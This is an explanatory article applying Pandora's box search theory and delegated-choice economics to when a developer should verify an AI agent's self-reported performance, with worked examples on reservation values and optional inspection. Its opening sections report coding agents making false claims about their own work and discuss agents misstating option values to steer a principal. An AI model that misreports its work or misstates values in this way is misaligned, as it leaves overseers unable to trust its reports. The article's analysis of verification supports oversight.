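# When to verify an AI agent's self-reported performance: Pandora's box, optional inspection and delegated choice

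## What does a developer decide when an AI system reports on its own work?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and then reports to the person who set the task. That person rarely follows every step, so the report is often the main account of what happened. The person can rely on it, spend time or money checking whether it is true, or discard the work. Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s in two bodies of theory. The theory of costly search deals with which alternatives to examine when each examination takes time or money. In its standard model, Pandora's box, a searcher pays to open closed boxes that hold unknown prizes. The theory of delegation deals with how to use the advice of a better-informed party who may want something different. A developer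 judging an AI system's account of its own performance faces both problems.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case of this decision. A user asked a coding agent to repair a server that kept raising errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls meant to create the tables at start-up and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected. The routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment, so the change did not do what the report claimed.

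Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled. Mistaken trust also creates extra work. When users challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took on average 4.3 further user turns and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, which excludes the user's pauses between messages.

Restarting a server is a quick check, but many checks take longer. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, reports that an expert takes 109 minutes on average to review a model's deliverable, at $86 in wages, compared with 404 minutes and $361 to do the task from scratch. Quick checks can also miss what the developer cares about. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late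 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the automated tests, even after the study adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Expert review is also unreliable, since the maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

The effort of checking also depends on how the work is presented. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners and report that AI tools make code easier to produce while reviewers' attention stays scarce. Their respondents were more willing to review an AI-written patch if it had a limited scope, a stated rationale, evidence of validation and a person accountable for it. In open-source projects, the person who runs the agent and the person who reviews the result are often different people. The theory below assumes that whoever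 decides whether to check also bears the effort of checking.

### The parties and the terms

Economists call the party who hands over a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. Here the developer is the principal, who decides what to adopt and spends the resources needed for checking, and the AI system is the agent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that this framework fits AI agents when the agent has private information that the principal must spend resources to observe and the agent's goals diverge from the principal's.

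*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that, in economic theory, a gap in information can lead an agent to act against the principal's wishes even when the two have identical incentives. The database repair could be such a case, since nothing in it requires the agent to have wanted to mislead anyone. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports that accurately, as an open scientific question. The developer can make the immediate decision without answering that question, because the payoff depends on whether the patch works.

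An *option* is anything the developer could adopt, such as a patch, a plan or a trained model; the search literature calls it a box. A *self-report* is the agent's statement of how good its proposal or performance is. *Inspection* means learning an option's value at a known cost. In the basic theory, inspection reveals that value exactly, which METR's maintainers show to be an idealisation. *Unchecked acceptance* means adopting an option without inspecting it.

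### The test for one option

Suppose the agent offers a single option whose value to the developer, X, is uncertain. The developer also has a sure alternative worth a, such as keeping the old code. Inspection costs c. Write E[X] for the expected value of X, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities, and assume that the developer cares only about such averages (economists call this risk neutrality). The choices then compare as follows:

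- accepting unchecked pays E[X];
- taking the alternative pays a;
- inspecting, and then keeping whichever is better, pays E[max(X, a)] − c.

To compare inspection with unchecked acceptance, write (y)⁺ for y when y is positive and for 0 otherwise. The larger of X and a equals X plus any amount by which a exceeds it, so max(X, a) = X + (a − X)⁺. Put this into the third payoff, cancel E[X], and inspection does at least as well as unchecked acceptance exactly when

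E[(a − X)⁺] ≥ c.

The larger of the two also equals a + (X − a)⁺. By the same step, inspection does at least as well as taking the alternative exactly when

E[(X − a)⁺] ≥ c.

Inspection is the best of the three choices when both inequalities hold.

The left side of the first inequality is the *loss avoided* by inspecting a patch the developer would otherwise accept. Inspection helps only when the patch turns out worse than the alternative, and the benefit is the difference in value between the two. The left side of the second inequality is the *gain found* by inspecting a patch the developer would otherwise reject, which helps only when the patch turns out better than the alternative.

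Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, derives both inequalities and shows that the smaller of the two left sides is the value of the information, which is the most a developer should give up to get it. The left sides differ by E[X] − a. The developer needs to check only the loss avoided if the option looks better on average than the alternative, and only the gain found if it looks worse. Information is worth most when E[X] equals a and the developer has no other basis for choosing.

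Suppose a patch is worth 100 if it works, with probability 0.8, and −200 if it breaks something, with probability 0.2. Inspection costs 10 and the alternative is to do nothing, so a = 0. Accepting the patch unchecked has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Inspecting it first has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70, because the developer discards a bad patch. The loss avoided is 0.2 × 200 = 40 and the gain found is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so inspection is the best choice until its cost reaches 40. Between 40 and 80, inspecting still beats doing nothing, but accepting unchecked beats both. A developer whose rules forbid unchecked acceptance will therefore inspect in that range, even though the inspection costs more than the loss it avoids.

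Suppose the inspection cost for the same patch stays at 10 but the probability of failure varies. The loss avoided is 200 times that probability, which covers the cost if failure is at least 5% likely. The gain found is 100 times the probability of success, which covers the cost if failure is at most 90% likely. The developer should inspect between those limits. A report that the patch works saves an inspection only if it lowers the probability of failure from 20% to below 5%. If the agent would report the same thing about a broken patch, the probability stays at 20%.

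The best choice depends on the value of the alternative as well as the odds. With the original probabilities and an inspection cost of 10, the developer should inspect if the alternative is worth between −150 and 87.5. Below that range, the alternative is so poor that the developer does better to accept the patch without inspecting it. Above the range, the alternative is good enough to take without paying to inspect the patch. Search theorists call the upper limit, 87.5, the patch's *reservation value*.

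*GDPval* provides figures for roughly applying the gain-found condition in dollars. It estimates the cost of a fixed routine in which the model tries the task, an expert reviews the result, and the expert does the task if the result falls short. Ignoring the model's own small cost, the routine costs $86 for the review plus $361 for the expert's work times the probability that the result falls short. This is less than the cost of going straight to the expert only if the model succeeds more than about 24% of the time. The routine therefore cost more than the expert alone with GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, and less with GPT-5, which succeeded 39% of the time.

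Whether review also beats using GPT-5's work unchecked depends on how much a bad deliverable costs the user, which the benchmark does not measure. Graders judged about 29% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to the expert's to be bad or catastrophic, and most often found the losing ones acceptable but weaker. If only the bad and catastrophic ones do any harm, review is worth its cost once each of them would leave the user roughly $490 worse off than hiring the expert. A wrong figure in a contract could easily cause a loss that large, though a clumsy slide probably could not.

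In practice, checking also comes in degrees. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI draft for a defect and is more likely to find one the longer they search. If a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and the worker loses 600 minutes if it slips through, they should not check at all when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective (5 / (600 − 10)). This is the loss-avoided condition applied to the first minute of checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it without verification, or delegate it and verify the result. It finds that a tiny difference in the worker's ability to catch errors can abruptly change which option they choose. The decision about the patch above also changes abruptly, since the developer should inspect it at a cost of 39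 but not at 41.

### Three options, and an agent who knows more

The harder cases use an invented example. A developer wants to speed up a slow service and could adopt one of three changes. Values and costs are in the same unit.

| Option | Value to the developer | Expected value | Inspection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 or 0, with equal chance | 50 | 10 |
| B | 60 for certain | 60 | 5 |
| C | 200 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 20 | 5 |

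Option A might be a rewrite that either works or changes nothing, B a routine fix with a known benefit, and C a long shot. Inspecting B reveals nothing new, so its inspection cost of 5 matters only if the developer must inspect B before adopting it.

If only one of these is available and the alternative is worth 0, the developer should accept it unchecked. None of them can turn out worse than 0, so an inspection has no loss to avoid. A, for example, is worth 50 unchecked and 40 with an inspection. If B is available as a sure alternative worth 60, the loss avoided by inspecting A is 0.5 × 60 = 30 and the gain found is 0.5 × 40 = 20. Both exceed the inspection cost of 10, and inspecting A with B in reserve is worth 70. For C, the loss avoided is 0.9 × 60 = 54 and the gain found is 0.1 × 140 = 14. Both exceed the inspection cost of 5, and inspecting C with B in reserve is worth 69.

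So inspecting either option is better than taking B unchecked, but the one-option test cannot settle which to inspect first, or whether to inspect the other if the first disappoints. Martin Weitzman solved that problem in 1979 for a searcher who must open a box before taking it. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe his rule as surprisingly simple. The solution is much less simple when the searcher may take a box unopened.

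When the best policy is too hard to compute, researchers look for a simpler one with a *guaranteed fraction*, the minimum share of a benchmark's expected payoff that the policy earns on average in any instance of the problem. A policy that guarantees one third, which the literature calls a 3-approximation, earns at least 20 on average whenever the benchmark earns 60, and it may do far better in a typical case. How reassuring the fraction is depends on the benchmark, which may be the best payoff that any policy could achieve or the payoff of someone who knew every value without having to inspect.

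Developers often do not see A, B and C side by side, either. They ask an agent to search the possibilities and propose one. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies how much a principal loses this way when the agent's interests differ from the principal's. In the example, C might be worth 200, but the agent prefers B and proposes it, so the developer gets a sound option without learning of the better one.

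An agent that can also misstate values does more damage. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) point out that the standard theory of delegated choice lets the agent choose the proposal but assumes that it reports its value truthfully. They drop that assumption. Suppose A is worth 0, and the agent proposes it anyway and reports 100. A developer who believes the report gets 0 instead of the 60 that B would have provided. A developer who inspects discovers the truth and falls back on B, for a net 50 after subtracting 10 for the inspection. The equal chances in the table no longer apply, because an agent that favours A may be most likely to propose it when it is worthless. The one-option test still requires a probability that A is good, and that probability now depends on how the agent decides what to propose.

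## In what order should options be inspected if nothing can be accepted unchecked?

Suppose the developer can see options A, B and C, with no agent choosing among them, and must inspect an option before adopting it. A software team that requires a review of every patch follows such a rule. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for any number of options. His example was a research department comparing two cheaper ways to make a product. The department had to develop a technology before using it or learning how much it would save.

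In Weitzman's version of Pandora's box, the searcher knows the fee for opening each box and the probability distribution of each prize before she starts. The prizes are independent, so opening one box teaches her nothing about the others. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can change her plans after seeing each prize. When she stops, she keeps the best prize she has found, even if she passed it over earlier, or takes a fallback, worth 0 in the example. She aims to maximize the expected value of the prize she keeps minus the total fees paid. Weitzman also allowed for inspections that take time, but the version below does not.

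A complete plan has to cover every possible series of findings. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, point out that the number of these series grows exponentially with the number of options. Twenty options with two possible values each produce more than a million combinations, whereas Weitzman's solution needs only twenty numbers, one per option.

### The reservation value and the rule

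The reservation value s of an option with value X and inspection cost c is the solution of

E[(X − s)⁺] = c.

The left side is the gain from inspecting the option when the developer already has a sure alternative worth s. This gain falls as s rises, so only one s solves the equation if the inspection cost is positive. As with the patch whose reservation value was 87.5, inspecting is better than taking the alternative only if the alternative is worth less than that s.

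For an option worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes p(R − s) = c, provided that s is not negative. So s = R − c/p, which gives the three reservation values:

- A: 100 − 10/0.5 = 80
- B: 60 − 5/1 = 55
- C: 200 − 5/0.1 = 150

The rule then runs as follows.

1. Find the highest reservation value among the options not yet inspected.
2. Compare it with the best value found so far, counting the fallback.
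3. If the reservation value is higher, inspect that option and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, or if no options remain, stop and adopt the best one found.

Fu, Li and Liu (2022) state this even more simply in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. Each closed box has its reservation value written on the lid, and when the searcher opens a box, she replaces that number with the value of the prize. She always goes to the box with the largest number, opening it if it is closed and taking the prize if it is open. If every number is negative at the start, she opens nothing.

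In the example, the developer inspects C first. If C is worth 200, the search ends, because 200 exceeds the other two reservation values, and the developer nets 195. If C is worth 0, A comes next. A value of 100 ends the search, since it exceeds B's 55, and leaves 85 after two inspections. If A also fails, the developer inspects and adopts B, for a net 40. The expected payoff is

0.1 × 195 + 0.45 × 85 + 0.45 × 40 = 75.75.

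### Why the long shot comes first

Inspecting C first earns more than inspecting A first, even though C has the lowest expected value of the three. Starting with A and then continuing as well as possible earns 74.75. Both plans end with C if it works, otherwise A if it works, and otherwise B, so they differ only in what they spend on inspection. A developer who starts with A always inspects C too, because even a successful A, at 100, is worth less than C's reservation value. A developer who starts with C skips the inspection of A when C works, which happens one time in ten, and this saves 10 × 0.1 = 1 on average.

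In Weitzman's example, a department must decide which of two technologies to develop first. Alpha costs 15 to develop and would save 100 or 55 with equal chance. Omega costs 20 and would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The department should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and has the higher mean and the better worst case. With Weitzman's delays and an interest rate of 10% per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9. Beyhaghi and Cai drop the delays and obtain reservation values of 140 for omega and 70 for alpha.

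These margins are small, but a wrong order can reduce the payoff by much more. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) examines a natural shortcut called one-step lookahead, in which the searcher always makes the inspection that would give the highest expected payoff if it were the last. In the running example, the searcher starts with B, which nets 55 on its own against 40 for A and 15 for C. With 60 in hand, the searcher chooses A over C, because the earlier calculation gave 70 for A and 69 for C, and inspects C last. The expected payoff is 72. Scully and Terenin cite other cases in which the gap between this shortcut and the best policy is arbitrarily large.

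The reservation value depends only on how good an option might turn out to be. If A's bad outcome were worth 70 instead of 0, its expected value would rise from 50 to 85, but its reservation value would stay at 80 and the developer would still inspect C first. The developer's expected payoff would rise to 82.5. If A's bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of 0, neither the order nor the expected payoff would change, because the developer would discover the problem before adopting A.

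Spreading an option's possible values further apart without changing their mean raises its reservation value or leaves it unchanged. An option worth 20 for certain, with C's inspection cost of 5, would have a reservation value of 15, compared with C's 150. Weitzman therefore recommended considering unlikely but very valuable prospects for early investigation. Estimates can also be fairly rough without changing the order. C stays ahead of A until its inspection cost rises from 5 to 12, or until its chance of success falls from 10% to about 4%.

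### Why no policy earns more

Weitzman proved his rule by induction on the number of closed boxes. He showed that if a plan opens another box before the one with the highest reservation value, moving the latter to the front improves the plan. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a shorter proof that also yields a formula for the expected payoff.

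Their argument borrows an idea from finance. Imagine an investor who pays for the inspection of an option and in return receives any value above s if the developer adopts it. For C, the investor pays 5 and receives 200 − 150 = 50 with probability 0.1, which breaks even on average. The equation that defines s makes this true of every option. The developer now inspects for free and keeps the option's *capped value*, the smaller of its true value and its reservation value:

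κ = min(X, s).

The investor breaks even only if the developer adopts the option whenever it turns out to be worth more than s. If the developer finds that C is worth 200 and adopts something else, the investor has paid for the inspection and receives no reward. The actual problem has no investor, so the developer bears this loss.

To make the argument exact, let I be 1 if a policy inspects the option and 0 if it does not, and let T be 1 if the policy adopts the option and 0 if it does not. The option contributes T·X − I·c to the payoff. The developer decides whether to inspect before learning X, and the other options hold no clues about it, so I is independent of X. The expected inspection cost E[I·c] therefore equals E[I·(X − s)⁺]. Because the developer cannot adopt an option without inspecting it, T is never larger than I. It follows that

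E[T·X − I·c] = E[T·X − I·(X − s)⁺] ≤ E[T·X − T·(X − s)⁺] = E[T·κ].

The last step holds because subtracting the part of X above s leaves min(X, s). The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when the policy accepts every option that it inspects and finds to be worth more than s. The inequality relies on T ≤ I, so it can fail if the developer may accept an option unchecked.

The developer adopts at most one option, so the total contribution of all the options cannot exceed the largest capped value, with the fallback counted as 0. Every policy's expected payoff is therefore at most E[max κ], the expectation of the largest capped value.

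Weitzman's rule reaches this limit for two reasons. First, it always accepts an inspected option whose value X exceeds its reservation value s. The remaining options all have reservation values no higher than s, so the search ends there. Any value found earlier must have been below s, or the search would have stopped before reaching this option.

Second, the rule always adopts the option with the largest capped value. To see why, compare the adopted option with any other:

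- If the other option is still closed, its reservation value is no higher than the adopted option's value or reservation value, so its capped value cannot be larger.
- If the developer inspected the other option later, its reservation value is no higher than the adopted option's, and its value turned out no better.
- If the developer inspected the other option earlier, its value was below the adopted option's reservation value, since the search went on, and it was also no better than the value adopted.

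In the example, A's capped value is 80 or 0, B's is always 55, and C's is 150 or 0. The table compares the largest of these three values with what the developer earns.

| Finding | Probability | Net payoff | Largest capped value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is worth 200 | 0.10 | 195 | 150 |
| C is worth 0, A is worth 100 | 0.45 | 85 | 80 |
| C and A are both worth 0 | 0.45 | 40 | 55 |
| Average | | 75.75 | 75.75 |

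The columns differ in every row because the capped values spread the cost of inspection differently. The developer who finds 200 in C has paid only 5, but the capped value deducts 50 because it also covers the nine in ten searches of C that find nothing. The two columns have the same average, as the proof implies.

The proof also explains the losses from a bad order. A developer who starts with A has a 0.05 probability of finding it worth 100 and then abandoning it for C at 200. This forfeits the 20 by which A exceeded its reservation value, so the average loss is 1, which equals the gap calculated above. The order B, C, A loses 2.75 on average, because B always exceeds its reservation value by 5 and the developer abandons it 55% of the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg use the same capped values to study delegated search.

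### Why one number per option is enough

Since the values are independent, inspecting one option leaves the reservation values of the others unchanged. The only finding that matters for the next step is the best value so far. A closed option's reservation value is how good an alternative would have to be before inspecting that option stopped being worthwhile for the developer.

The equation for s can treat the inspection as the last one, even though the developer might carry on searching. If the developer holds an alternative exactly equal to the highest reservation value, no other option is worth inspecting, so the search would end after the option with that reservation value is inspected.

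Weitzman's rule is a special case of a more general result by the statistician John Gittins. In the general problem, as Scully and Terenin describe it, a decision-maker chooses among several independent processes and advances one at a time while the others stay as they are. The best-known example is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler learns the odds of several slot machines by playing them. The *Gittins index* of a process is the sure payment at which stopping and continuing with that process are equally good, and the best policy always advances the process with the highest index. Each option in Weitzman's problem is a short process that the developer can advance twice, first by inspecting the option and then by adopting it. Gittins's theorem came first, but Weitzman reached his result independently and, according to Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, researchers noticed the connection only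 later.

Beyhaghi and Cai report that Kleinberg and colleagues extended the rule to inspection in stages. For example, a developer might run cheap automated tests on a patch and pay for an expert review only if the results are promising. Each option gets a new reservation value after each stage of its inspection, and the developer always works on the option with the highest current value. The developer must still complete every stage of an option's inspection before adopting it.

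### What the order depends on

Weitzman warned that his rule depends on its assumptions more than one might suppose. One assumption is that the options' values are independent. Suppose instead that C builds on A, so that C can be worth 200 only when A is worth 100, while each option's own odds stay the same. The reservation values do not change, but the developer should now start with A, because if A fails, C must have failed too and the developer saves the cost of inspecting it. Starting with A gives an expected payoff of 75, against 73.5 for starting with C.

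Options in AI development are often correlated. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, give the example of a company that runs small tests before choosing a design and training method for a large language model. If one combination does badly, others that share a component with it probably will too. In their version of the problem, the company minimises the time spent on tests plus the training time of the design it picks. Their method takes at most four times as long, on average, as the best policy that fixes its order of tests in advance. They cite a proof that no such guarantee is possible for correlated options when the goal is to maximise value minus cost, as it is in this section.

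Limits on the search can also change the best order. If the developer had time for only one inspection, the best choice would be B, which comes last under the rule. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) constructs a case with expiring options in which Weitzman's order does arbitrarily badly, because reservation values don't depend on deadlines. Being able to return to an earlier option also matters. For a searcher who must take or reject each prize on the spot, Beyhaghi and Cai describe a simple threshold policy that still secures at least half of the best achievable payoff.

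The developer must also know the odds. Belloni, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading*, apply the rule to a firm that can send a request to several language models in turn, paying for each answer and using only one. They treat the rule as an ideal benchmark because the firm rarely knows in advance how good or how costly each model's answers will be. Their method learns the reservation values from experience. Its total shortfall against the benchmark grows roughly with the square root of the number of requests, so the average shortfall per request shrinks towards zero. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves a similar bound for Weitzman's original problem when a searcher repeatedly faces the same unknown distributions.

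Finally, the rule assumes that an option must be inspected before it can be accepted. In the example, the developer pays 5 to inspect B in 45% of searches and learns nothing from the inspection.

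## When is it better to accept an option unchecked?

A developer who may skip inspections can improve on Weitzman's rule by inspecting C, then A, and adopting B unchecked if both fail. This saves the cost of inspecting B, and the expected payoff rises from 75.75 to

0.1 × 195 + 0.45 × 85 + 0.45 × 45 = 78.

Adopting B at once, with no inspections, pays 60. Inspecting C and A is therefore still well worth the cost.

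Researchers call this version of Pandora's box *nonobligatory* or *optional inspection*. It keeps Weitzman's other assumptions, including independent values and known odds. Guha, Munagala and Sarkar (2008), in *Information Acquisition and Exploitation in Multichannel Wireless Networks*, considered a sender who can spend time and energy testing a radio channel before transmitting on it, or can transmit on an untested "backup" channel. Doval posed the problem in economics ten years later, with a student who can visit a school before choosing it but can also enrol without a visit. According to Fu and colleagues, the wireless paper stayed little known among computer scientists working on Pandora's box.

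### The range in which an option is worth inspecting

Suppose the developer's only options are A and a sure alternative worth a, between 0 and 100. Before subtracting the inspection cost, inspecting A gains an average of 0.5 × a over accepting it unchecked and 0.5 × (100 − a) over taking the alternative. Both gains must cover the inspection cost of 10, so A is worth inspecting only when a is between 20 and 80.

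The upper limit is A's reservation value. Doval calls the lower limit the *backup value*, the number b that solves

E[(b − X)⁺] = c.

At this alternative, inspecting the option and accepting it unchecked are equally good. Below it, the developer should accept the option unchecked.

A developer can also use the two limits to account for inspection costs. As in the capped-value proof, a developer who inspects A can treat it as worth at most 80. Doval shows that a developer who accepts A unchecked can treat it as worth 80 when it succeeds and 20 when it fails, which averages to 50, A's true mean.

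C has a backup value of about 5.6 and a reservation value of 150, so it is worth inspecting for a much wider range of alternatives. B's backup value of 65 exceeds its reservation value of 55, so no alternative would make B worth inspecting. Doval proves that the developer never needs to inspect such an option, whatever else is available, and can treat it as a sure alternative worth its mean.

Another of her results shows that once the developer holds an alternative at least as good as every remaining backup value, being free to skip inspections adds no value, and Weitzman's rule is the best policy from there on. B provides an alternative of 60, well above the backup values of A and C, so the developer should apply Weitzman's rule to C and A with 60 as the fallback. This is the policy that earns 78, so no policy earns more.

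If B is no longer available and the fallback is worth 0, the developer should still inspect C first, but adopt A unchecked if C fails. This yields 60 on average, compared with 51 if the developer had to inspect A.

### Why one number per option no longer suffices

Weitzman's rule assumes that an option must be inspected before it is accepted. When inspection is optional, a closed option is also a fallback worth its mean, until it is inspected. Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, trace the difficulty to this choice between two actions. Gittins's theorem covers processes that can be advanced in only one way, whereas a closed option can now be either inspected or accepted immediately. Doval proves that no rule based on a single index per option is always optimal.

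Even with only two options, allowing unchecked adoption can change which one to inspect first. Suppose a developer has two possible fixes, each costing 10 to inspect and worth 0 if it fails. The steady fix is worth 100 with probability 0.8, and the stretch fix is worth 110 with probability 0.4. Their reservation values are 87.5 and 85, so under Weitzman's rule the developer inspects the steady fix first. With optional inspection, the developer should inspect the stretch fix first and, if it fails, adopt the steady fix unchecked. This averages 82 after inspection costs, compared with 78.8 for inspecting the steady fix first and 80 for adopting the steady fix without inspecting either.

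The steady fix is the better option to inspect, but it is also a much better option to accept unchecked. Doval shows that the only reason to pass over the option with the highest reservation value is to keep it as a fallback that the developer can accept unchecked. If the developer would inspect it next anyway, it is better to inspect it first.

With three options, the best inspection order can depend on the result of the first inspection. In Doval's example, a student chooses among three schools. Each visit costs 0.25, and the fallback is worth 0. The table raises one of Doval's prizes from 1.5 to 1.8 because the two orders compared below tie at 1.5.

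| School | Possible values | Backup value | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 1 (25%), 2 (50%) or 5 (25%) | 2 | 4 |
| Coin-flip | 0 or 3 (50% each) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Long shot | 0 (67%), 1.8 (28%) or 10 (5%) | 0.375 | 5 |

The student should visit the long shot first and enrol there if it is worth 10. If it isn't, the expected payoffs from that point, excluding the cost of the first visit, are as follows.

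| Value of the long shot | Coin-flip school next | Solid school next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.625 | 2.5625 |
| 1.8 | 2.625 | 2.6625 |

If the long shot is worth 0, the student should visit the coin-flip school. If the coin-flip school is also worth 0, the student should enrol at the solid school without visiting it. If the coin-flip school is worth 3, the student should visit the solid school too, because it might be worth 5.

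Holding 1.8 adds nothing to this plan, because the student always ends up with something better, at least on average. It does help a student who visits the solid school next, because it protects against that school's worst outcome of 1, and this is just enough to reverse the order.

*Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best order can depend on earlier findings even when every option has only two possible values.

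### When the best policy stays simple

Doval identifies cases in which these complications disappear. In one, the options' ranges from backup value to reservation value are nested, as A's range of 20 to 80 lies inside C's range of 5.6 to 150. The option with the highest reservation value then has the lowest backup value, so the best option to inspect is also the one the developer loses least by inspecting. The developer follows Weitzman's order, and only the last remaining option can be worth accepting unchecked.

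The ranges nest if all options have the same inspection cost and mean, and each option's distribution is a more spread-out version of the next. Weitzman's order also remains optimal if inspection costs are equal, the options' values follow the same symmetric distribution around different means, and no option's mean exceeds another's reservation value.

She also gives two conditions that must hold before it can be right to stop and accept an option unchecked while others remain:

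- its mean must be at least as high as every other reservation value;
- its backup value must be at least as high as every other mean and the best value found so far.

These conditions can quickly rule out unchecked acceptance, but meeting them does not prove that it is best. For example, the solid school meets both when the coin-flip school is the only other one left and the student has found nothing. Enrolling in the solid school at once yields 2.5, but visiting the coin-flip school first yields 2.625.

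Zhang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Pricing Information in Search with Nonobligatory Inspection*, derive a clear rule for a buyer who purchases reports on identical options. While at least two options remain closed, the buyer inspects the one with the cheapest report unless the best find so far exceeds that option's reservation value. When only one option remains closed, the buyer inspects it only if the best find lies between its backup and reservation values.

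In their example, each of two options is worth 0, 5 or 10 with equal chance, and each report costs 1. The backup value is 3 and the reservation value is 7. If the first option turns out to be worth 10, the buyer keeps it. If it is worth 0, the buyer takes the second option unchecked. If it is worth 5, the buyer pays for a second report, because that raises the expected value of the choice by 5/3, which is more than the report costs.

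### A fixed list and one possible switch

Beyhaghi and Cai (2022), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Optimal Structure and a PTAS*, prove that there is always an optimal policy consisting of an ordered list of options to inspect, a threshold for each step, and one option reserved as the fallback. Fu and colleagues independently proved an equivalent theorem. The order therefore doesn't need to change after every inspection, although the school example might suggest that it could.

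1. Inspect the next option on the list.
2. If the best value found so far is above the threshold for that step, switch to Weitzman's rule for everything still closed, including the reserved option. From then on, accept nothing unchecked.
3. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
4. If the list runs out without a switch, accept the reserved option unchecked.

The policy can change its order at most once, and it can accept only one particular option, the reserved option, unchecked. If the list is empty, the policy accepts the reserved option immediately. Under the theorem, the policy may also use Weitzman's rule from the start.

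The student's list is the long shot and then the coin-flip school, with the solid school in reserve. The threshold after the first visit is 1.5. If the student finds 1.8, which exceeds the threshold, they switch to Weitzman's rule and visit the solid school next. If they find 0, they continue to the coin-flip school, where the threshold is 2. In the running example, the list is C and then A, with B in reserve.

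The proof depends on when a value in hand is worth anything. Suppose the developer holds an alternative a, and the best policy might still end by accepting some closed option unchecked. Beyhaghi and Cai show that a then adds nothing to the expected payoff. If one option remains, the developer accepts it and receives its mean, whatever a is worth. If several remain and the developer inspects one of them, there are two possibilities:

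- After a low find, unchecked acceptance is still possible, and the same reasoning applies to the smaller set of options.
- After a find high enough to rule out unchecked acceptance, the developer holds something better than a, so a no longer matters.

Each set of closed options therefore has a threshold, the largest alternative that adds nothing. Up to the threshold, the developer can act as though the search had found nothing. The next step then doesn't depend on what the search has found, so the list is fixed and always ends with the same option. Above the threshold, the best policy never accepts anything unchecked, so Weitzman's rule is optimal. Beyhaghi and Cai also show that once a search passes its threshold, it stays above the later ones, so the developer never switches back to the list.

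The remaining difficulty is choosing the list, since the thresholds are easy to compute once it is fixed. Each threshold is the value of the alternative at which switching to Weitzman's rule yields as much as continuing down the list with no alternative. For the solid and coin-flip schools, continuing yields 2.625, and Weitzman's rule yields the same with an alternative worth 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5.

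### Why the best list is hard to find

A computer can find the best policy by working backwards through every combination of closed options and the best value found so far. Guha and colleagues count K × 2ⁿ such combinations for n options with K possible values each. With three values per option, 20 options give about 3 million combinations, which is manageable, but 60 options give more than 3 quintillion.

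Fu and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is *NP-hard*. Any method guaranteed to find it quickly for large numbers of options would also give fast solutions to many well-known problems that have no known fast general method. One of these is the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The proof translates each such set into a search problem whose best policy shows whether the split is possible.

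Every option in their construction is worth 0, ½ or 1, has a mean below ½ and has a reservation value of at least ½. These conditions settle everything in the policy except the order in which the developer checks the options. If the developer finds an option worth 1, the search ends. An option worth ½ beats the mean of every unchecked option, so after finding one the developer switches to Weitzman's rule. If every option but one turns out to be worth 0, the developer accepts the last one unchecked.

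Leaving an option with a high inspection cost until last may avoid that cost, but an option with a high reservation value is a good one to inspect early. Fu and colleagues give each whole number its own option and add two more. One of these has both a high cost and a high reservation value, and the best policy keeps it as the fallback. The other divides the number options into those before it in the order and those after it. The costs and probabilities are set so that the best order makes the sums of the numbers in these two groups as nearly equal as possible.

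The proof depends on the middle value. Guha and colleagues show how to find the best policy quickly when every option is worth either 0 or the same amount R. Suppose the fallback succeeds with probability q. Another option, with success probability p and inspection cost c, is worth inspecting if (1 − q) × p × R > c, because inspection helps only when that option works and the fallback would have failed. The developer inspects the options that pass this test in decreasing order of p/c, stops at the first success, and accepts the fallback unchecked if none succeeds. The developer finds the best policy by trying each option as the fallback.

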